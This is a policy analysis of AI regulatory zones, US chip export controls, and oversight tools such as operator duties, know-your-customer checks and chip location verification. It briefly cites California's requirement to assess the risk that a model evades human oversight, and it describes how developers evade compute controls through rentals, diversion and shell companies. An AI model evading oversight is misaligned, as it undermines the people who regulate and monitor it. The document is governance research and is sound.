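| EU AI Act | Documentation, copyright policy, data summary, safety tests, incident reports and security | Usually nothing |
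| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours | Nothing, unless someone develops or runs it partly in New York |
| California's SB 53 | Doubtful, because the company has no link to California | Doubtful for the same reason |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Depends on whether the company has a link to Illinois | The same |
| Copyright in the training data | The host's law, plus the EU duty to have a policy | The host's law |
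| US chip export licensing | Applies if the chips are controlled | The same |

For the model it sells, the company gained almost nothing by moving to the zone except the host's copyright rules. However, the AI Act's preamble excludes a model the company keeps for itself if it uses the model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

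It is unclear when an internal model counts as essential to a product. The Commission could argue that it does if it wrote much of the training data for the model on sale. The company would reply that it had used the internal model as a research tool. Even if the company won that argument, its documentation for the model on sale would have to describe where the training data came from, so the Commission might at least learn that the internal model existed.

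Internal use is the larger gap partly because the second model might well be the more capable of the two, since a company can use a new model internally for months before selling it. The second model could also speed up work on the next one, and it would be dangerous if stolen. Outsiders would have fewer chances to notice a problem, because there would be no customers to complain and no outside researchers testing the product.

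The company's sales would give the European regulator some influence over it, and the regulator could threaten to fine it for breaches involving the first model. But the regulator cannot fine the company for breaking a duty that does not apply to the second model.

California closes more of this gap than Europe does. SB 53 makes large developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. They must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months. If the company in the example had its headquarters in San Francisco, these duties would cover both models, wherever it trained them. The state would still rely heavily on the company's own assessment, but it would know enough to ask the company questions.

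A zone offers the most to a developer that has no base in California and has a valuable use for a model it never sells. Few developers fit this description today, because most leading American developers have their headquarters in California. Those that fit could include a foreign government or a company that works for one.

### The claim that regulation drives AI away

Companies often warn that strict rules will send AI development abroad. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects several examples. OpenAI warned the US government in March 2025 that regulatory arbitrage would move development to places with little oversight. The next month, in a British government consultation on AI and copyright, it said that companies choose where to train based on "regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance". In a survey by Tech Nation, a network for British technology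 companies, 43 percent of founders said they were considering moving their headquarters out of the UK. Powell told Semafor that the Gulf could attract small start-ups struggling with uncertain rules in the United States and Europe.

OpenAI's warning to the British government is plausible, because whether copyright law applies depends on where training happens, and Stability did train outside Britain. The same warning makes little sense for the AI Act, because a developer cannot escape it by moving its chips.

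If a law applies to any model offered in a market, a company can instead avoid it by staying out of that market. In 2024, Meta withheld a new AI model from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. This denied Europeans access to the model but didn't change where Meta trained it. Companies can also easily threaten to leave without doing so. In May 2023, Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave.

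Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, disputes the warnings' assumption that safety rules slow developers enough to matter. After Congress reformed American drug approval and let the regulator charge fees, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" where firms test new products under supervision. The sandbox cut the average time to authorization by 40 percent, and participating firms raised about 15 percent more money. Abiri also cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who blames Europe's lag in technology mainly on fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules and restrictive immigration policy.

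Abiri adds that developers would face regulation in China, the rival American companies usually mention. China's generative AI rules have been binding since 2023, and Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while regulators assessed it. Even so, 346 services had registered by March 2025.

Some of this evidence could support the other side. A sandbox attracts firms partly by making the rules easier to satisfy, as zones do. Six months is also a long delay for a frontier model. Abiri accepts that badly designed rules can be costly, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, which raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

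The examples do show that regulation need not be slow. They don't measure whether anyone moved, which is the question for a zone.

### Do data laws move data centers?

The evidence on personal data laws is better, and it suggests the opposite, because some countries gained data centers after tightening their rules. Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026), in *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, tracked data center openings in 158 countries from 2010 to 2024. They used an AI model to rate each country's law on sending personal data abroad from 0 (no rules) to 6 (every transfer needs approval). A person independently rated a random sample of 20 laws and gave each the same score as the model.

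During the period, 71 countries had a law at least as strict as the EU's, which scored 4. Kässi and Lehdonvirta compared how openings changed after a country adopted such a law with how they changed over the same years in countries that had not yet adopted one or never did.

Across all countries, a strict law was followed by about 0.7 extra data centers a year, a 21 percent increase, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. The increase was clearest, at about 1.3 a year or 33 percent, in countries whose industries sell mostly to consumers and so handle a lot of personal data. Richer countries gained about one a year, but the evidence for this is weaker. Poorer countries and those with fewer consumer industries showed almost no change.

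Several checks support the idea that the laws caused the increase. Data center openings were not already rising faster in the countries that later adopted strict laws. Crypto mines, which don't process personal data, did not increase afterward, although they might have if governments had been courting data centers of every kind. Neighboring countries did not lose data centers, but this check could not detect a shift between more distant places, such as Europe and the United States.

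The result for consumer economies is somewhat fragile. Kässi and Lehdonvirta tested six groups of countries, which makes a chance finding more likely. When they corrected for this, the result was statistically significant only if they also limited the influence of extreme values. They found a larger effect on capacity in consumer economies, about 79 megawatts a year compared with an average of 17 before, but the database records each site's latest known size, which may include later expansion.

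One explanation for how a strict law could attract data centers is that it makes companies do a minimum share of their computing at home. Suppose computing costs $1.00 a unit abroad and $1.20 at home, and a company that did all of it abroad must now do 40 percent at home. Its average price rises to $1.08. If each 1 percent rise in price cuts its use by about 2 percent, it will use 14 percent less computing in total, but the amount it does at home will rise from nothing to about 34 percent of its old total. The law therefore raises costs and still attracts data centers. If computing at home were much more expensive, the fall in total use could outweigh the larger home share.

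Data laws bring computing into a country because the duty stays with the customer's data and because many services need servers close to their users. A law on training runs would not have the same effect, because a training run has no users waiting for a reply and a developer can put it wherever power and chips are available. Safety duties that depend on where training happens would give developers a reason to leave, whereas duties tied to sales would not.

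Kässi and Lehdonvirta also note that they did not separate ordinary servers from the specialized chips that frontier training needs. A strict data law might bring a country many new data centers while its companies kept using frontier models trained abroad.

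## How do export controls reach data centers in third countries?

US export controls apply to an advanced AI chip wherever it goes, so a zone cannot waive them. Since November 2023, suppliers have needed an American license to sell such chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. Chinese developers could still rent the chips from data centers in Southeast Asia, and many did. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 closes most of that gap by requiring a license to supply large foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies. These rules are meant to keep computing power from China, and they impose very few requirements on an American developer that trains a model in a foreign zone.

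### Why the law follows the chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology. A company may need a license to export a listed item from the United States, to send it from one foreign country to another, or to transfer it within a foreign country. A change in the item's user or use counts as a transfer. So if a company in a Dubai free zone sold its AI chips to another company in the zone, the sale could need a US license, even though the chips didn't cross a border and the zone charged no duty on them.

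Many advanced AI chips never pass through the United States. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. American law covers them under the foreign direct product rule, which applies to certain goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. US rules normally exempt a foreign-made product that contains only a small share of American parts. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the newest rule has no such exemption, so the chips would still be controlled if they were put into a server made in Malaysia.

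Whether a shipment needs a license depends on its destination, the buyer and the intended use. For the Gulf zones, the destination alone is enough to require one, because the Emirates, Oman, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia are all on US lists of countries for which these chips need a license. Honduras, India and the Philippines are not on those lists, so a supplier could equip a zone there without a license, provided no other rule applied because of the buyer or its customers.

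American officials mostly enforce these rules through the companies that sell the chips, much as they enforced FATCA through American payers. A supplier that breaks the rules can face a fine of twice the value of the sale, and its executives can go to prison.

BIS can also put a foreign company on its Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a license before dealing with that company. In October 2023 it listed two Chinese chip companies and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, foreign factories making chips for these entities would then need an American license to deliver the chips.

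### The headquarters rule and the AI Diffusion Rule

The headquarters rule, in force since November 17, 2023, requires a license for advanced chips going to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company operates. The embargoed countries include China, and US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out that exporters therefore cannot rely on a buyer's address in Singapore, the Emirates or Malaysia.

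In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a much broader rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It extended licensing to almost the whole world. Eighteen allies got easier access, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* notes that the exception for allied countries excluded buyers with a parent company based elsewhere. Most other countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, faced limits on how many chips they could import.

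Small orders did not need a license. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* gives the limit as 26.9 million total processing performance (TPP) per buyer per year. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit was about 1,700 H100s.

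Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which American companies and allied governments had protested.

The announcement also put the headquarters rule in doubt. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the headquarters requirement for the most powerful chips into a section on worldwide licensing, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had now said it would not enforce the new requirements in that section. Exporters asked whether they still needed a license to supply Chinese subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. On May 31, 2026, BIS answered in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that they did and that the requirement had never lapsed.

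Quartz (2026) quotes a BIS spokesperson calling the guidance a clarification of rules in place since 2023. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* instead describes an opening that the Commerce Department itself created, and reports that it is unclear how many chips were exported through it. BIS may be right about the law, but it took a year to issue the guidance. The guidance also let legitimate data centers keep using and repairing chips they already had, so it did little about any that Chinese subsidiaries had bought in the meantime.

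### How Chinese developers came to rent chips in Johor

The headquarters rule covered buying chips but not renting them. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that its rules did not cover providing computing power over a network. BIS confirmed this in 2014, before anyone trained models on thousands of chips. A Malaysian company could therefore buy Nvidia chips without a license and rent them all to a developer in Beijing.

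In May 2025 BIS warned that a supplier might need a license if it knew a customer would use the chips to train a model for Chinese military intelligence or for weapons of mass destruction. Ordinary commercial developers could still rent them.

Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, was well placed to supply these customers. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and allowed only limited growth from 2022. Builders went instead to Johor, which had land, electricity and a short cable route to Singapore. Chinese AI companies could rent space there as easily as anyone else, although they were not the builders' main intended customers.

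In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data for an AI model. The company had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center, which let it use the chips without bringing them into China. Carrying the data by plane avoided months of sending it over a network.

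The Johor–Singapore SEZ came too late to play much part in this. It offers some companies, including some in AI-related businesses, a 5 percent tax rate for up to 15 years. It covers an area more than four times the size of Singapore, so many of Johor's data centers are now inside it. But Chinese developers could rent in Johor because of a gap in American law, which they could also have used in a country without any zones.

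How much they rented is uncertain. The economist Alicia García Herrero estimates that 32 percent of data center capacity in four host countries has links to China, with an upper bound of 63 percent. The wide range suggests that outsiders have trouble learning who owns or uses a data center. The estimate also includes ordinary servers, and Chinese owners fall under different export rules from Chinese tenants.

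The Institute for Progress, which designed the Special Compute Zones, estimates that chips rented abroad make up 23 percent of China's total computing power. The estimate is uncertain, partly because most rental contracts are private and nobody knows how many chips smugglers have brought into China. If the estimate is about right, losing every foreign rental would seriously set back Chinese developers but leave them with more than three-quarters of their computing power.

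### Diversion and the Megaspeed case

Renting was legal, but it was illegal to divert chips, which means sending them to a forbidden buyer after telling the supplier they are for someone else. The largest recent case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports allegations that the company funneled more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies through subsidiaries in the region. That amount is about a quarter of the estimated cost of the computing hardware in a one-gigawatt site. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with American inspections.

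Indonesian officials raided the office of Megaspeed's local subsidiary as part of an inquiry the FBI had requested. They found server racks with no AI chips, which suggests nobody had ever installed the chips there. Import records alone would not have revealed this.

*AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* (Tang, 2026) reports that Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed.

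Host states can act against diversion under their own laws, such as those against fraud, even if they will not enforce American export law. In early 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about where servers would end up.

A company on the Entity List can also work through affiliates that are not listed. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its controls to affiliates at least half owned by listed companies, but it suspended the change that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps the change suspended until January 10, 2027. For advanced chips, the headquarters rule covers many of the same affiliates, since it applies to any company with a Chinese ultimate parent, listed or not. The rule is harder to apply when Chinese founders have moved their company to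 Singapore and given it a new headquarters and a new parent company.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed its new rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect on November 19, when the government published it. It is an interim final rule, so it is already binding, but BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and may still revise it. Unusually, the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

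The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply advanced chips to a foreign data center if the supplier knows that the data center will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies covered by the headquarters rule. Under US export law, a supplier who is aware that this is highly probable counts as knowing it, so suppliers cannot avoid the requirement simply by not asking. Suppliers and data centers must also check their customers' direct and indirect owners.

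A significant amount is anything over 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s. The 300 servers in The Wall Street Journal's report probably held eight chips each, which would put that data center at about three times the threshold.

New Carlisle has more than a thousand times as much computing power as the threshold, so no Chinese developer could rent a frontier site without triggering the rule. A smaller rental could still produce a fairly capable model. In a year at 40 percent of peak speed, 760 H100s would perform nearly 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes a systemic risk.

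A developer might try to stay under the threshold by renting from several data centers. The rule therefore adds together "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share work and data as one system. If the developer connected its rented sites for a single training run, BIS could argue they were linked. But unrelated operators might not know they shared a tenant.

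The rule also covers an operator that takes on Chinese tenants after it has bought its chips. Data centers that were already serving such tenants above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". BIS cannot switch off their chips, so it is threatening to restrict their future purchases. This should worry an operator that plans to expand, but one that has finished building may prefer to keep its tenants and earn what it can before the chips become outdated.

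No license is needed for "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show a customer. BIS does not consider these the same kind of security threat. The exemption could be hard to police, because Chinese companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba run large recommender systems and also develop AI models. An operator that supplies only machines and power may not be able to tell which its tenant is working on.

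The new rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even when no Chinese party is involved. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these five countries unusually high. Buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the shipment. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. A country that opened a zone for displaced Chinese tenants might therefore soon be added.

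The rule also makes it harder for a Chinese company to design its own AI chip and have a foreign factory produce it. Factories already had to presume that an advanced chip was restricted unless they could show otherwise, and the rule gives designers in certain countries fewer ways to overcome that presumption. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter licensing for the whole country.

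### One order under each rule

Suppose a supplier wants to send 1,000 servers, each with eight H100s, to a data center in Johor. The order totals about 127 million in total processing performance (TPP), more than ten times the threshold in the new rule. Whether the supplier needs a license depends on the buyer, the buyer's tenants and the date.

| Buyer | From November 2023 | AI Diffusion Rule, if the US had enforced it | After the May 2026 guidance | From November 19, 2026 |
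|---|---|---|---|---|
| American cloud company | No license | License or general approval | No license | No license, but the supplier must report the shipment |
| Malaysian company with local tenants | No license | License or special approval, within limits | No license | License |
| Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company | License | License | License | License |
| Malaysian company with a Chinese tenant | No license | License for the chips, whoever rents them | No license | License, because of both the country and the tenant |

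According to BIS, the Chinese subsidiary always needed a license, though a supplier might have believed otherwise between May 2025 and May 2026. The headquarters rule was easy to get around because a Chinese company could rent servers instead of owning them. The Malaysian company's Chinese tenant could use the same servers for the same work as the subsidiary, but nobody needed a license until November 2026 because the Malaysian company owned the servers.

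The AI Diffusion Rule would have dealt with this more bluntly, by requiring a license for almost every large order for Malaysia. Even an American cloud company would have needed approval, and it could have placed no more than 7 percent of its computing power in any one country outside the group of allies. The new rule puts no such limit on American companies. They lose their exemption, and need a license like any other operator, only if they rent more than the threshold to Chinese customers.

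Some buyers' license requirements would change if the order went to a different host. In Abu Dhabi, every buyer in the table would need a license, including the American company, because the Emirates was already on an American list. In the Philippine zone or in Próspera, only the Chinese subsidiary and the company with a Chinese tenant would need one. The zones' own rules don't affect whether a license is required in any of these cases.

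The new rule would barely hinder an American developer that wanted to train a model in Johor with less oversight. Its supplier would report the shipment, so the US government would know roughly how many chips went to Malaysia and who bought them. But the license exemption does not depend on what the developer trains or whether it tests the resulting model. BIS could set such conditions for the Gulf, where American companies do need a license.

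### Objections from hosts and industry

None of the governments in Ang's account defended renting chips to Chinese developers. Singapore said it did not condone companies using their association with the country to get around other countries' laws, and that it was discussing the details with Washington. Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country was prepared for the rule and would examine data centers more closely. Indonesia was asking companies how the rule might affect investment.

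Malaysia has a lot to lose because of Johor, and it had been trying to reassure Washington for more than a year. In July 2025 it began requiring a permit to export or transship powerful American AI chips. Three days before BIS filed the new rule, the Malaysian trade ministry said it was checking with customs officers whether any imported chips had left the country. These measures could reduce smuggling, but they don't address rentals, where the chips stay in Malaysia.

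Malaysian operators also have a complaint about fairness, because a local cloud company with only Malaysian customers now needs a license that its American competitor does not. BIS can argue, correctly, that an American company is easier to punish if it lies about its tenants. But the exemption also gives American companies a commercial advantage in five countries.

Data center operators were still working out what the rule meant. Serene Nah, who runs the American operator Digital Realty's Asia-Pacific business, stressed the day after the announcement that it was "still an interim rule". The law firm Morrison Foerster expects companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS will add up linked data centers. It also says some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals are contestable. Operators had relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions, so they could reasonably object if BIS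 now treated those rentals as violations.

China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). A host state that turns away Chinese tenants to satisfy Washington may therefore offend a major trading partner.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will review license applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) allowed the same kind of review from January for some sales to China itself. It covers chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 and requires checks to stop customers from giving others unauthorized remote access. A Chinese developer now depends on BIS's judgment whether it wants to buy these chips in Beijing or rent a large number of them in Johor. A more lenient administration could approve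 much of this trade without changing the rule.

### Remote access in Congress

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, as Li reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. The bill, which still needs the Senate's approval, would let the Commerce Department control remote access to restricted items directly. BIS wrote the November rule under its existing powers, which cover exports, reexports and transfers of the items themselves.

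That leaves a gap inside the United States. If a Chinese company rents chips in a Virginia data center, the chips stay in the country, and the November rule appears not to apply. The bill would let the department regulate that rental too. Without the bill, the rule might push some Chinese tenants out of Malaysia and into American data centers, where the US government could at least investigate them more easily.

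A law would also be more durable, because only Congress can repeal a statute. BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule four months after publishing it and could withdraw the November rule as quickly. However, the bill would give the Commerce Department a power without requiring the department to use it, so the practical effect would still depend on the administration.

### Controls on the model itself

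A developer can take a finished model out of a zone as a file, and chip controls do not stop this. The AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted it by requiring a license to export the unpublished weights of the most advanced models, if training had used more than 10^26 operations. The rule also covered weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology, so a foreign company that trained such a model in an Omani zone could have needed an American license to send it to another country. BIS never enforced this control, and the November rule removed it.

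On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), a Lawfare analysis, argues that the United States now licenses frontier models in practice, although a presidential order that same month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

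Anthropic is an American company, so the government had many ways to pressure it. The same action would be harder against a foreign company that trained its model in a foreign zone and served customers from there. Now that the control on weights is gone, American officials would probably have to threaten the operator's future supply of chips, but the developer would already have its model.

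## What could governments do about a zone that refuses to cooperate?

Chip licensing gives governments little control over a data center that already has its chips. If the host turned away inspectors, other governments could still pressure the company running the site, its customers, its banks and the makers of its next chips. The United States could do the most, because American companies run about half of the data center capacity in other countries, by one rough estimate. None of these measures would reliably stop a foreign company that owned its site and had a powerful state behind it. A government might get more from the host by bargaining before construction, as the United States did with the Emirates in 2025. But the two governments have published too little about that deal for outsiders to tell whether the Emirates is complying.

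| Measure | Who has to act | What it needs from the host |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on operators | The operator's home government | No law that stops the operator from obeying |
| Customer checks | Operators, under rules from their home government or their chip supplier's | The same |
| Satellite and power monitoring | Any government with good images | Nothing for satellites; grid data for power |
| Chip location checks | Chip designers and the US Commerce Department | Nothing for remote checks; access for inspections |
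| Certification of whole countries | A large group of trading nations | Access for assessors, or the host fails |
| Sanctions | The US Treasury and its counterparts | Nothing |

### Operators as regulators

Data center operators know a good deal about what their customers do. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that governments use this by having operators protect models from theft, keep records of each customer's computing, verify who customers are and what they report, and cut off those who break the rules. Airlines already do something similar when they check passengers' identities and refuse to let some board.

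Suppose an American operator rents out chips in an Omani zone, and a developer there has agreed to limit the size of its training runs. The operator can tell from its billing records how many chips the developer used and for how long, and probably from basic data on how the hardware is working whether the chips are training a model or running a finished one. If the developer went over its limit, the US government could order the operator to report it or stop the run, even if Omani officials did nothing.

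The operator could not tell what data the developer used or whether it had tested the model for dangerous abilities, because that would require access to the developer's code and data. With more research, developers might be able to prove such things without revealing the rest of their work.

The US government would also need the legal power to give these orders. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which was in effect only until January 2025, required operators to report foreign customers that trained very large models. Under that order and the rules proposed to carry it out, the government could have made operators cut off a customer or even a whole country. However, this power applied only to foreigners with a record of using American cloud services for hacking, so training a dangerous model would not have triggered it.

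The host could make it a crime to hand over the operator's records, and the operator would have to break one country's law or the other's. When FATCA created a similar conflict, foreign governments gave way because their banks needed payments from the United States, but a host with one large data center might decide differently.

An operator may also be reluctant to report its customer. Google builds data centers for its own models, and Amazon has close financial ties with Anthropic, which uses Amazon's chips at New Carlisle. Heim and colleagues warn that operators and developers with such close ties have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, since both profit from fast progress. They suggest outside scrutiny and a whistleblower program.

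The proposal also depends on many countries adopting it. If only American operators had these duties, developers could rent compute in countries with weaker oversight. Foreign customers might also leave because a government could misuse its access to an operator's records for spying.

### The study of 775 projects

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, estimated how many data centers outside the United States have an American operator. They searched 193 countries with an AI tool and found 775 projects in 123 of them. They then took the details from news articles, government announcements and industry reports, and reviewed every entry by hand. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024.

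The projects, some of them still planned, represent about $360 billion of investment. An operator could be a company that ran the site or sold cloud services from it. Few projects publish their chip counts, so the study uses investment as a stand-in for computing power.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
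| Chinese, including sites in China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| From the host country, other than China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| From another foreign country | 12% | Negligible | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects, but theirs were much larger than average. Another firm estimates that 54 percent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American companies operate 48 percent of the rest, the US government could claim jurisdiction over about 76 percent of the total, either because the site is on American soil or because the operator is American.

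The biggest limitation is the 36 percent of investment with no known operator. If American companies ran all of it, their share would be 84 percent instead of 48. Investment is also an imperfect guide to computing power, since construction costs differ between countries. Chinese projects are hard to find in public sources, and the data predate the Gulf campuses that companies announced in 2025.

Operators also play different roles. The study's starting list of operators included Equinix, which mainly rents out space and power for other companies' machines. Such a company could cut off a tenant's electricity, but it would know much less about the tenant's computing than Amazon knows about its cloud customers.

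A developer avoiding American law would look for a site with no American operator, so such sites matter more here than the average one. The study found more than $10 billion of projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa. A host country can also require a local operator, as India does for its tax holiday.

### Customer checks

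*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed requiring companies that rent out large amounts of computing power to identify their customers, as banks must. An operator would verify the identity of any customer above a threshold, keep records and report customers that matched the government's description of high risk.

Operators bill by the chip-hour, so they can easily work out how close a customer is to a compute threshold. At 40 percent of peak speed, for example, a customer would need about 70 million H100 chip-hours to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53.

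Egan and Heim preferred these checks to a complete ban on renting chips to Chinese customers. An operator can end a rental at any moment, but a supplier cannot take back a chip it has sold. The operator can also allow a small project and refuse a large one, whereas a chip sold for a small project could later be used in a large cluster.

The November 2026 chip rule already makes many foreign data centers check who owns their customers. But the check is for Chinese ownership, so a developer from anywhere else could pass without testing its models. A government would have to add questions about how large the training runs are and whether the developer has met its safety duties.

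A customer could hide behind a shell company or divide its work among several operators so that none of them saw the whole amount. Operators could catch some of this by sharing information, but they would miss a developer that owned its chips, because it wouldn't be a customer of any of them. Egan and Heim suggest that companies might have to keep the same records on their own large clusters.

They also say the United States needs foreign partners for the scheme to work in the long term. Without them, a local operator in a zone with no such rule would have no reason to check anyone. The United States could give the operator a reason by making the checks a condition of its next chip delivery.

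### Watching from outside

A government can photograph a zone from orbit without the host's permission. A frontier site is too big to hide from satellites or power grid monitoring, as Rahman (2026) notes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* Grid monitoring usually requires help from the host's power company or from a neighbor that sells it electricity. A site that generated its own power could avoid grid monitoring, but its turbines and fuel deliveries would still be visible.

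A frontier site usually takes more than a year to build, so other governments that spotted the construction in satellite images would probably have time to object before training began. The images would not show what was being trained there, so they are most useful for deciding when to use another measure, such as questioning the operator or delaying a chip delivery.

Spreading a training run across many smaller sites would make detection harder, according to Rahman.

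### Checking where the chips are

Location verification means finding out where a chip is after it has been sold. The most promising method measures how long the chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known location. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets an answer two milliseconds after sending a message, the chip is at most 200 kilometers away and could be in Johor. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would need at least 26 milliseconds.

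A smuggler can delay the chip's answer but cannot make it travel faster than light. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the think tank IAPS, therefore rates this method as harder to fake than GPS, though much less precise. Someone could still defeat it by making another machine answer in the chip's place, so the chip's digital identity has to stay secret.

The United States does not yet require any of this. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports location checks, says that working prototypes exist on Nvidia's H100 chips. Nvidia announced its own monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. The company described it to Tom's Hardware as a "customer-installed software agent" (*Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*), so an operator that wanted to avoid monitoring could presumably choose not to install it.

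In May 2025 eight members of Congress from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips (Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*). The US semiconductor trade association opposed it in March 2026, calling the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays that report, says the bill was still only a candidate for inclusion in the annual defense bill in mid-November.

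The checks could be inspections, company statements or remote signals. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, points out that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose among them and gives it up to a year to impose the requirement. The bill describes inspections only as "periodic", and Rehman reasonably objects that operators could move chips before an inspection they knew was coming. A shorter timetable may be possible, since Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists several kinds of check that could be ready in about a year.

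The most thorough recent assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It recommends remote checks, with an independent company running the servers, and physical inspections when something looks wrong. According to the report, this approach would have a substantial but manageable cost and produce useful leads on smuggling, but it has serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. Someone would have to follow up the leads, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the Bureau of Industry and Security as extremely short of resources.

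Location checks would help more against smuggling than against an uncooperative zone. A host could refuse physical inspections, and remote checks might show every chip where its supplier had sent it even while the developer ignored safety rules. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes a similar objection, that chips in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with links to China.

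Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced chip, with a check before the chip could connect. If the system worked, the US government could disable a site after delivery, which it cannot do with chip licensing. Foreign buyers would then have a strong reason to look for chips without the check.

### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposed that an international organization certify countries whose AI rules and enforcement meet a minimum standard. Member countries would ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries, and would stop selling those countries specialized chips and other things needed to build AI.

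Aviation has a similar system. If a country's safety oversight falls short of international standards, the American aviation regulator can stop that country's airlines from opening new routes to the United States.

Certification suits the problem of zones because the host country would pass or fail as a whole. A host that enforced strict rules elsewhere but exempted a zone would risk its other exports. The FATF grey list also affects a whole country, even if only one zone caused the trouble.

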